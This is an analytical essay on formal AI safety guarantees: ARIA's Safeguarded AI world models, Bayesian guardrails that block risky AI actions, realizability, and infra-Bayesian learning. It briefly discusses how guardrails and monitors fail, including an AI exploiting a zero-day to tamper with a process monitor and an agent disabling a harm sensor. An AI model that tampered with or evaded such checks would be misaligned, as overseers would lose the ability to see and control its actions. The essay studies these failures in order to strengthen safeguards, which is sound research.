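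If the abstract model uses the credal set of all weighted averages of these two distributions, the upper probability of a fall is 0.02, which is the true value. If the engineer instead records only a separate interval for each outcome, the intervals are: 0 to 1 for staying, 0 to 0.98 for docking and 0 to 0.02 for falling. The set then includes a distribution in which the robot stays with probability 0.98 and falls with probability 0.02. If that distribution applies at every step, the robot eventually falls with probability 1. Both abstractions are sound, but only the credal set gives a useful bound. Neither is enough to prove that the robot leaves the corridor within two moves, although the real robot always does.

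Kelvin's main error was leaving convection out of his model of the Earth's cooling. Verifying the model as a sound abstraction of the physics of the Earth's interior would have prevented this error. Verification could still have missed nuclear fusion in the Sun, because the physics of the time did not include fusion.

Physical laws are also not enough by themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws. Such facts have to come from observation, where hidden causes and missing variables can again mislead. The approach would also require an immense amount of computation, and Dalrymple and colleagues call it very ambitious.

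### People as sets of possible behaviour

An accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence, and people would probably be unable to understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a nondeterministic world model instead, which specifies a set of ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then checks that the specification holds for every one of them.

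Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes steadily to a stop in half a second. If pedestrians may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, then during braking the robot covers 0.25 metres and a pedestrian covers at most 1 metre. A robot that starts to brake whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres will therefore stop before any contact. The proof doesn't depend on pedestrians' intentions, so it holds even for someone who wants to be hit. It does not cover someone running at 5 metres per second, for whom the robot would have to start braking at 2.75 metres, or someone who picks the robot up and drops it. The robot would also hardly move in a narrow corridor with many pedestrians, because someone would usually be within 1.25 metres.

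A worst-case guarantee is useless when people can cause the harm by themselves. If the set of possibilities includes someone who pushes others down the stairs, the worst case is a violation whatever the robot does. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, gives an example of a specification that avoids this problem. It counts only cases in which someone is harmed with the AI in control but would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing and all other unknowns were the same. The probability of such a case must be below 1 in 10,000.

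However, a specification of this kind depends on causal facts that no experiment can fully settle. In the hospital example, 22.5 per cent of patients die if everyone is treated and 35 per cent if no one is, and a large randomised trial would reveal both figures. But no patient is both treated and untreated, so the share who would die if treated but live if untreated could be anything from 0 to 22.5 per cent. A verifier that uses the upper limit would reject a treatment that reduces deaths by 125 per thousand patients.

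### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could ever build a sufficiently accurate world model, for instance because the world is chaotic. They reply in three ways:

- **Uncertainty.** The model can include uncertainty about itself, and the verifier then weakens the guarantee to match. The (1 − ε)ⁿ rule is their example.
- **Capability.** The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, it should be predictable enough to model.
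- **Openness.** Every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes them explicit.

The replies work better against some structural errors than others.

| Structural error | Uncertainty | Capability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing influence | Covers it if the allowance is large enough | Applies if the AI's plan depends on the influence | Reviewers may notice that a range is too narrow |
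| Wrong causal structure | Covers it if the allowance applies to the effects of actions | Applies strongly, since a reliable plan requires knowing what actions do | Reviewers can challenge each causal link |
| Missing transition | Covers it only if outcomes with probability zero also get an allowance | The AI may know of a transition that the reviewers do not | The model contains nothing to challenge |
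| Missing outcome | Covers it only if the specification forbids harm in general terms | Does not apply to side effects that the AI has no need to predict | The model contains nothing to challenge |

The reply about uncertainty is sound, but the size of the allowance has to come from outside the model, like ε in the collider case and Γ in the hospital. The argument from capability shows only that an accurate model could exist, not that people could build or understand one. A planner also needs to predict only the route it intends to take, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, such as the robot on the windy line falling down the stairs, because they happen without any plan.

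Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a developer who does without a world model still makes assumptions. They add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it. But some strategies assume much less than others. A robot with locked wheels is safe in any wind the wheels can withstand, however likely or unlikely a move is to succeed. Defenders of the framework could reply that the assumption about the wheels is itself a small world model. If so, the best defence against structural error may be to design systems that need only small models.

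### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one construction

Dalrymple wanted ARIA's modelling language to have a single construction that could express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. He argued that probability alone is not enough, because some sets of possibilities come with no distribution and have no natural uniform one.

A model can combine known probabilities with uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it. For example, when a robot meets a pedestrian, the designers know how likely each outcome is for any given action by the pedestrian, but they assign no probability to which action the pedestrian will choose.

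| Pedestrian | Robot arrives | Robot stalls | Robot collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps clear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Steps out | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The convex set contains these two distributions and all their weighted averages. With weight t on stepping out, the probabilities of the three outcomes are

(0.95 − 0.15t, 0.05 + 0.12t, 0.03t), for every t from 0 to 1.

The numbers in each row express Bayesian uncertainty, and the unknown t expresses Knightian uncertainty. The upper probability of a collision is 0.03.

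Dalrymple's proposed sets differ from ordinary credal sets in two ways. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the probability that the process never produces an outcome. And if the set contains a distribution, it also contains every version of it with lower probabilities. Including these versions leaves the upper probability of a collision at 0.03 but reduces the lower probability of arrival from 0.80 to 0. Such a set can therefore be used to bound the probability of harm, but not to guarantee that the robot ever arrives.

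The construction is a monad, a mathematical structure with a rule for chaining steps. For each outcome of one step, the rule allows any distribution in the set for the next step and collects all the combinations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to pass on the left or the right, and the pedestrian also picks a side. The upper probability that both take the same side is 1 if the model puts the coin toss first, because the pedestrian's choice may then depend on it, and 0.5 if the pedestrian chooses first.

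The modeller thus has to know who learns what, and when, and a mistake about this is a structural error. Participants in the programme's first workshop called the dependence on order very inconvenient. They asked whether a variant could avoid it and come closer to a structural causal model, in which each variable's dependencies are explicit.

### Two redundant parts

Dependence also matters for redundancy, one of the oldest methods in safety engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if two redundant parts each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n² (once in a million uses when n = 1,000). They suggest that this could apply to a car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, or to several AI models that screen inputs for malicious requests.

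If two parts each fail with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁶. Without independence, the probability of a joint failure could be as high as 10⁻³, because the parts cannot fail together more often than either fails alone. Adding a third such part would lower the first figure to 10⁻⁹ but leave the second at 10⁻³. The true probability may lie between the two figures. For example, if fog blinds both of a car's sensors on one trip in 10,000, they fail together at least that often, which is a hundred times the rate for independent sensors. The model that assumed independence left out the influence of fog.

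A credal set cannot represent independence exactly, because the set of independent distributions is not convex. Suppose that parts from a good batch never fail and parts from a bad batch fail independently with probability 0.001. Averaging the two cases with equal weight gives each part a failure probability of 0.0005. If two parts were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0005², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, but under the average both fail with probability half of 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging has the same effect as a hidden common cause, as if one coin toss had decided the batch for both parts.

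How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the engineers know when they build the set. If they know that each failure rate is at most 0.001, they can include all the independent distributions that meet this limit, along with their averages. The upper probability of a joint failure then stays at 10⁻⁶.

But if the engineers do not yet know the failure rates, the set has to include the four cases in which each part is certain to work or fail. Every possible distribution is a weighted average of those four, so the convex set contains them all and the assumption of independence is lost. If the engineers later learn that each part fails with probability 0.001 and discard every distribution with other rates, the upper probability of a joint failure is still 0.001.

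The engineers could instead require that the second part fails at most once in a thousand times even when the first has failed. Averaging probability distributions that meet this condition gives another that meets it, so the condition can be used to define a credal set, and it brings the bound back to 10⁻⁶. But it is hard to establish by testing. For 95 per cent confidence, the engineers would need to observe about 3,000 failures of the first part with no failure of the second, which would take about three million trips if the first part fails once per thousand trips.

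The 2024 framework avoids the problem with convexity because its formal definition lets a world model return any set of distributions, but ARIA's proposed semantics requires convex sets. Convex sets can cover a missing influence if they are wide enough to include its effect, and a wrong causal structure if they bound the effects of actions directly, as Manski's method does. They can also cover a missing transition if the model includes the state it leads to, but not a harm that the model has no variable for. This coverage loosens the bounds, and designers must also either give up independence or replace it with a condition they support separately.

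### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA first looked for applications in which structural error was unlikely. One of Dalrymple's criteria was that a field be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulties should come from the number of moving parts, not from a lack of scientific consensus or trouble measuring the phenomenon. Small differences in starting conditions also should not swamp the predictions. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. In a later edition of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple aimed for world models at Levels 2 to 4.

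According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the theorists it funded included specialists in imprecise probability, the field that includes credal sets. ARIA also reports that a separate team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Starting with well-understood fields was sensible for a demonstration, but success there would have shown little about how well the method works when mechanisms are missing from the world model.

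In November 2025 the programme cancelled the selection of a team for its machine-learning work. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team would have developed would soon arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

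Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, the programme's second thesis, confirmed the change. Ammann, by then the programme's director, moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to software tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. She also thought countries had become less likely to agree soon to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

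These reasons do not rule out imprecise world models. Ammann still wants a language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she considers the move from probabilistic to imprecise models progress. She also observes that as AI makes proofs larger and easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit. Structural errors would then account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

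Ammann treats climate science, epidemiology and macroeconomics as a separate frontier, where the aim is to improve scientific models rather than certify autonomous systems. She writes that because causal structure is uncertain in these fields, they may need richer representations of uncertainty and a shift in verification "from correctness to consistency".

Consistency is a useful check, since a model whose parts contradict one another or the data must be wrong somewhere. But it is much weaker than a safety guarantee. The hospital's naive causal graph is free of contradictions and fits the records exactly, yet following it would mean withholding a treatment that works. The programme therefore now offers the weakest kind of assurance in the fields where structural error matters most.

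### Caution without prediction

Readers on the forum LessWrong had questioned whether cautious world models would help much. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's plan, imagined a screen that shows which programs are running on a computer. An AI might tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to include every possible zero-day.

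In the forum's discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic used this case to argue that conservatism helps little. The model has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits a flaw, because otherwise a cautious verifier will never let any code run. The critic concluded that most of the work is predicting the world well, which might take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

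A small calculation supports the critic. Suppose one program in 10,000 contains an exploit and the model cannot distinguish it from the others. If the verifier assumes the worst, every program has an upper probability of harm of 1, and the verifier rejects them all. If it uses the average, every program has a probability of harm of 1 in 10,000, and the verifier accepts all of them or none. Making the verifier more or less cautious moves the threshold but does not help it identify the program with the exploit.

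A defender of the paper replied that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter for the specification, over the range of outputs the AI may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure without a complete model of its users. The critic answered that any chain of events might affect the relevant variables, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting everything else. The critic also argued that existing tools can handle bridges and protocols. The defender thought the approach could extend further. For example, a detailed model of the human body might show whether a new drug is harmful, even if it leaves out many facts available to the AI that designed the drug.

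Engineers can assume the worst about a component with little downside when it is isolated, as the seL4 kernel isolated the camera software on the unmanned helicopter. An AI system that advises a government has no such barrier around it. Its effects depend on what people do with the advice, and a verifier that assumed the worst about their response would block good advice along with bad.

The critic in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues also required that people be able to read the relevant variables from the model and define harm in terms of them. This is difficult when a neural network has learned the model from raw sensor data, because the model's internal variables have no labels. The defender agreed, but suggested training a model to predict chosen variables directly, or having people and language models build one by hand. Either way, someone has to choose the variables, and any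 harm that nobody thinks of will again be a missing outcome.

The critic also asked how anyone who is cautious over a million models could ever act. The defender replied that many models can disagree about the details and still agree on what matters. For example, someone who knows nothing about a building may give each possible floor plan less than a one-in-a-million chance, yet be almost certain that the building has a door.

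## A Bayesian bound on harm when the true theory is missing

A verifier can take many models into account, weighting each one by how well it has predicted the data so far. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use such weights to build a safety check for AI systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, the check does not understate the true probability of harm. The proofs assume that the true theory of the world is among those the system considers.

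### Searching for a plausible but pessimistic theory

The check is a guardrail, a program that examines each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that seem too risky. It works from a list of theories, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability that a given action will cause harm. The guardrail starts with a prior weight for each theory and uses Bayes' theorem to update these into new weights, called the posterior. A theory gains weight when it gave the observed data a higher probability than its rivals did.

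Suppose that three theories remain and that they disagree about some action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average prediction is the sum of the last column, about 0.8 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the action. But if C is right, the action has an even chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote may overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk can't be lower than the correct one. Always using the highest estimate, however implausible the theory behind it, would block far too many actions, so the guardrail uses a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

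### The bound for independent data

The simpler result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, which is C in the table, and blocks the action if τ̃ predicts too much harm. Write w(τ) for a theory's posterior weight, h(τ) for the harm it predicts and τ\* for the true theory. With probability 1, there is a point in the data after which

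h(τ\*) ≤ h(τ̃).

The proof first shows that the true theory ends up with the largest weight. Each observation multiplies the odds of τ\* against a rival by the ratio of the probabilities that the two theories gave it. The logarithm of this ratio is positive on average, and its average is the KL divergence between the two theories. The odds therefore grow without limit. For an infinite list, the proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, and the list must be countable. Once τ\* leads,

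w(τ\*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ\*) h(τ\*).

The first inequality holds because τ\* has the largest weight, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ\*) gives the bound. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to reach that point.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's own actions affect what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent. The true theory may then never take the lead, but it is unlikely to lose much of its weight. Let p\* be its prior weight, T the probability it gives to the data so far, and M the average probability that all the theories give to the data, weighted by their priors. By Bayes' theorem,

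w(τ\*) = p\* T / M.

The weight can fall below δp\* only if M/T exceeds 1/δ. This ratio behaves like the betting monitor's wealth on the windy grid, in that its expected value never exceeds 1 when the data come from the true theory. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp\*.

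The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm prediction among those it keeps. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps A and B and gives 2 per cent, while α = 0.005 also keeps C and gives 50 per cent. If α is below δp\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the highest prediction is never below the true probability of harm. For 1,024 theories with equal priors and δ = 5 per cent, α must be below about 0.00005.

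### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list specifies which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, with random noise added to each payout. The agent knows the arms' features but not the list. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, the machine explodes and the episode ends. This imitates a business in which the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the experimenters ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

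The experiment compared the two cautious guardrails with one that used the average prediction and one that was given the true theory. When the limit on harm was low, the guardrail with the true theory allowed almost no explosions. At a limit of 10 per cent, even this guardrail allowed many, because if each of 25 actions carries a 10 per cent risk, 93 per cent of episodes would end in an explosion.

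The performance of the guardrail designed for dependent data varied strongly with α. With α close to 0, it rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The guardrail designed for independent data was about as cautious as the one for dependent data with a low α.

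In a separate test of accuracy, when α was large, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The simulations support the theory and show that its bounds can be very loose. They do not test the case of a missing true theory, because the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 candidates.

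### Where the proofs use realizability

Realizability here means that τ\* is on the list with a positive prior weight. The proof for independent data relies on this at each stage. A theory that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight whatever the data, so it can never have the largest posterior weight. The second inequality compares τ̃ with τ\*, so the search for τ̃ must have included τ\*. The last step divides by w(τ\*), which must not be zero. The proof for dependent data relies on realizability through the condition α < δp\*, which no positive α can meet if p\* is zero.

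Bengio and colleagues note that part of the first result still holds when the true theory is missing. The weight then concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. If there is a single closest theory, the same inequalities show that the guardrail's figure is at least the probability of harm under that theory. The figure may still be far below the true probability of harm.

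The statistician Robert Berk had studied this situation decades earlier in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. Later work identifies these as the values whose distributions are closest to the true one in KL divergence, though Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin show by examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) that this requires further assumptions.

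The theory closest to the truth in KL divergence can be badly wrong about harm, because the divergence measures how well a theory predicts all the data, and harm may be a small part of that. Suppose a delivery robot passes a door that is open on half of its crossings, and that it hits someone on one crossing in 1,000, independently of the door. The first theory has the correct collision rate but predicts that the door is open on 60 per cent of crossings. The second has the correct rate for the door but predicts a collision on one crossing in 10,000. The divergence from the truth is 0.0204 per crossing for the first theory and 0.0014 for the second. After 1,000 crossings, the typical odds are about 180 million to one in favour of the second theory, which understates collisions tenfold.

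The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one of which makes heads more likely by the same margin as the other makes tails. If the theories give heads probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5. After 100 tosses there is a 27 per cent chance that one theory has less than 1 per cent of the weight, and over time the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case, found by Peter Grünwald and John Langford, in which most of the weight stays on bad theories forever, although the favoured bad theory keeps changing.

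How well each theory fits the data also depends on which actions the guardrail allows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect their data, and finds that the posterior concentrates on theories that fit well given how often the learner has taken each action. A theory can therefore gain weight by accurately predicting the outcomes of permitted actions, even if it is wrong about blocked ones.

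Faulty records can cause a similar problem even when the true theory is on the list. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change. If the agent disables the sensor, the records count against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure, so it could block the tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

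### A hidden stock that runs out

Suppose a machine draws coolant from a sealed tank that holds enough for exactly 10,000 uses, and the machine catches fire on the next use. The engineers don't know about the tank. In each of their theories, every use causes a fire with some fixed probability r, independently of the other uses, and they give equal prior weight to every value of r on a fine grid.

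After 10,000 safe uses, a theory with rate r has a likelihood of (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The best theory is r = 0, with a likelihood of 1. A cautious guardrail might consider every theory with at least 1 per cent of that:

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.01, so r ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/10000) ≈ 0.00046.

The most pessimistic theory in this set puts the risk of a fire on the next use at about 0.05 per cent, although the fire is certain. The guardrail for dependent data would be no more cautious with α = 0.01, because it compares each theory with the combined weight of the theories above it, not just the best one.

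Searching for a pessimistic theory raises the estimate above the 0.01 per cent or so that averaging the theories would give, but making the search more cautious adds little. A cut-off of one in a billion would raise the estimate only to 0.2 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, the guardrail would have to include theories with 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ of the best theory's likelihood, and it would then block practically everything.

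The tank is a missing influence, and nothing in the data reveals it. Ten thousand safe uses are exactly what the theory r = 0 predicts, so a monitor that bets against the theories would give no warning before the fire. More data would only narrow the range around a wrong answer, as happened with Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age.

### Widening the list to all programs

One reply is to include every predictive computer program in the list of theories. Programs are countable, as the proofs require, and if some program describes the world correctly, it has a positive prior weight. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says the bounds assume "a sufficiently broad prior".

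Such a list would include the tank, since a program can easily describe a stock that runs out at use N. Suppose the fixed-rate theories get half the prior weight and these stock theories get the other half, of which each N receives a share of 1/(N(N + 1)), so that smaller stocks get more weight. The true theory, with N = 10,001, then has a prior weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the guardrail does block use 10,001.

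But it also blocks the first use, because the theory with N = 1 has a prior weight of 0.25 and predicts a certain fire on that use. Bengio and colleagues recognise overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor might help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. But even if people had used the machine 9,999 times without a fire, the theory that the next use starts a fire would still fit the data perfectly and have more weight than the true one. Any α small enough to keep the true theory would keep that theory too. A catch-all hypothesis would be no easier to use, since it assigns no particular probability to the data.

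Averaging over the wider list avoids the excess caution but gives up the protection. After 10,000 safe uses, the average predicted probability of a fire is 1 in 10,002, almost the same as without the stock theories. To do better, the engineers need other evidence, such as a gauge on the tank or a record of the machine's weight.

No algorithm can compute the posterior over all programs exactly, so any real system has to approximate it. Bengio argues that such approximations can approach the true posterior with more computing power, so safety could improve as AI systems grow more powerful. That is an advantage over methods that become less safe with scale, but more computing power improves only the weights on theories already in the list and does not add a missing one.

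Introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on the forum LessWrong, one co-author agreed that obtaining a system that computes such posteriors is the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

### Theories that cover only part of the world

Every theory in the 2024 paper has to predict all the observations, so an irrelevant mistake about a door could rule out the theory that was right about collisions. In the research poster *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen propose models that can make predictions at some times and abstain at others. A weather model, for instance, would be active only when the next observation concerns the weather. They report a proof that if the list contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the times when that model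 is active. They describe the corresponding bound on harm as work in progress.

This weakens realizability, because the list needs an accurate account of only the relevant part of the world. A partial model of collisions would no longer lose weight because of the door. But the machine would still need a partial model that is accurate at use 10,001, and such a model must include the tank. A model that is active only for the first 10,000 uses, and predicts that they are all safe, would be perfectly accurate but wouldn't help at use 10,001. The engineers also don't know which partial model is accurate, so they can't tell when the guarantee applies.

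### An honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different risk. It considers a neural network trained to answer questions about the world with the probabilities given by a Bayesian posterior based on a fixed dataset. The training must never reward the network for the consequences of its answers, since that could teach it to steer events. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much.

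The worry is that training might by chance produce a dangerous predictor, one that understates harm in so many related answers that a harmful plan gets past the guardrail. The main theorem bounds the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The possible predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both are small but do not prove it. To illustrate the scale, they imagine a chatbot that could do severe damage only if the guardrail made 10,000 wrong judgements, 100 for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence.

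The proof doesn't need realizability, because it measures danger by the posterior and not by the truth. Whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a question that, in the paper's words, is "not settled by our theorems". The stated scope covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself. It excludes:

- harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power
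- misuse by people, adversarial questions, and priors or data that someone has manipulated
- the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and of several predictors that interact
- corrections to the accuracy claims for finite data and computing power.

The broader case for accuracy and safety does rest on assumptions about the world, which the hidden tank puts to the test.

| Assumption | The hidden tank |
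|---|---|
| At least one causal model in the class is correct, and every model in the class has a positive prior weight. | Holds if the class includes stocks that run out. |
| As the data grow, they reveal as much about the causal model as all observable variables could. | The informative observation is the fire. |
| Every future variable has the same causal mechanism as some past variable. | Holds. "Fire if the tank is empty" applied at every past use, but the tank was never empty. |
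| With the exact posterior, the guarded system adds no more than an acceptable amount to the odds of harm. | Can hold, because the posterior itself measures the risk. |

The paper supports the first assumption by pointing out that its causal models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This makes realizability more plausible than it is for a short list of theories. But nobody can average over all possible explanations, so a component called the Explainer proposes a small set of them for each question, and it may leave out a mechanism that the models can express. If the Explainer never proposes a tank, it makes little practical difference that the class includes one.

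Even if the system considered the tank, it would use the average prediction, which was 1 in 10,002 in the example above. An honest predictor would report that figure. The fire requires only one error, whereas the theorem is designed for harms that require many coordinated errors.

### Is checking realizability the same as checking the world model?

The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the 2024 result is circular. To rely on the bound, one must show that the list contains a theory that is correct in the details relevant to harm. For a system that acts in the open world, this in its view amounts to verifying that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve. The essay adds that if realizability fails, the bound gives no guarantee at all, not even a weaker one. It does not regard this as a refutation and considers the mathematical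 gaps tractable in principle.

The first charge is right about open-ended settings but too strong as a general claim. Establishing that a list contains the true theory takes less knowledge than identifying that theory. In the bandit experiment, the designers knew that one of 1,024 lists was correct, and the theorem let them bound harm without knowing which one. Engineers can sometimes establish the same for a physical machine by opening it and tracing every pipe. Nobody can do that for all the ways people might respond to an AI system's advice, and the 10,000 safe uses show that a good fit to the data does not establish that the list contains the truth.

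The second charge is incomplete, because the proof for dependent data can still give a valid bound when the true theory is missing. The expected value of M/T never exceeds 1 as long as T is the true probability of the data, whether or not the true theory is on the list. Suppose the list contains a substitute theory with prior weight p that always gives the data at least c times their true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the substitute then keeps a weight of at least δcp. If α is below this, and the substitute never predicts less harm than the truth, the guardrail's figure is still a valid bound. The engineers therefore need a theory that fits well enough and does not underestimate harm, which is a weaker requirement than an exact description of the world.

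A small, persistent error will eventually break this condition too. The theory that is wrong about the door loses about 2 per cent of its likelihood relative to the truth with each crossing. After 1,000 crossings, c is typically around one in a billion, and it keeps falling. To keep meeting the condition, a theory has to avoid making predictions about matters it gets wrong. Partial models can do this by making no predictions at some times, and hypotheses that are themselves credal sets can do it by not fixing some probabilities to a single value.

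## Infra-Bayesian learning with partly specified hypotheses

The Bayesian bound needs a theory that predicts everything the system observes. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes this by letting a hypothesis specify some properties of the world and leave the rest to an imaginary adversary. Vanessa Kosoy developed the framework with Alexander Appel, and the podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a way to make decisions when the environment may not exactly match any hypothesis one can consider. Later work has produced learning algorithms with proven guarantees, which still require some hypothesis to be true of the world but allow it to be a partial description.

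### A rule for half of the bits

Suppose a machine receives an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that any computer could reproduce. A person would soon notice that the even bits are always 0. An ordinary Bayesian learner has no true hypothesis here, because each of its hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and none gets them right.

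*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post by Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy that launched the theory, uses a rule of this kind. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" becomes a credal set containing all probability distributions in which those bits are 0 with probability 1. Within this set, the upper probability that bit 10 is 1 is zero, while the probability that bit 11 is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

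Bayesian learners can sometimes find such a rule anyway. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) discusses a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They proved that a learner with a prior over all programs eventually predicts the even bits correctly, whatever the odd bits are. They left open whether it also learns the right probability when the even bits are 0 only 80 per cent of the time.

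Learners with narrower priors can do much worse. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and keeps alternating, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every long run, the learner gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side.

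A learner's hypotheses may also leave out the truth because the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) considers two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, in which case none of Alice's hypotheses describes Bob's strategy.

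### Planning against the worst case

A hypothesis that is a set gives no weights to its members, so the learner judges a policy π by the worst environment that the hypothesis h allows:

V_h(π) = min over environments e consistent with h of the expected total reward of π in e.

The best policy for h is the one with the highest V_h. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary adversary who picks the environment Murphy.

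Gelb illustrates the rule with a bet. A character called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and the bettor may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who thinks that Omega's choice has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet and accepts. But Omega can predict both the correct answers and what the bettor would say. Three times in four, the bettor would get at least one question wrong, and Omega asks one of those, so the bettor loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

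An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can fix the odds for each question without specifying how Omega chooses. In the worst case, every way of betting then loses money on average, so the bettor declines. By declining, the bettor forgoes the 5 cents per bet that an honest questioner would have paid.

A learner can avoid some of this loss by considering several hypotheses. One might leave Omega's choice open, and another might specify that Omega tosses a coin. The learner assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and it can learn from experience which hypotheses to rely on. It can represent its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true with an ordinary Bayesian prior.

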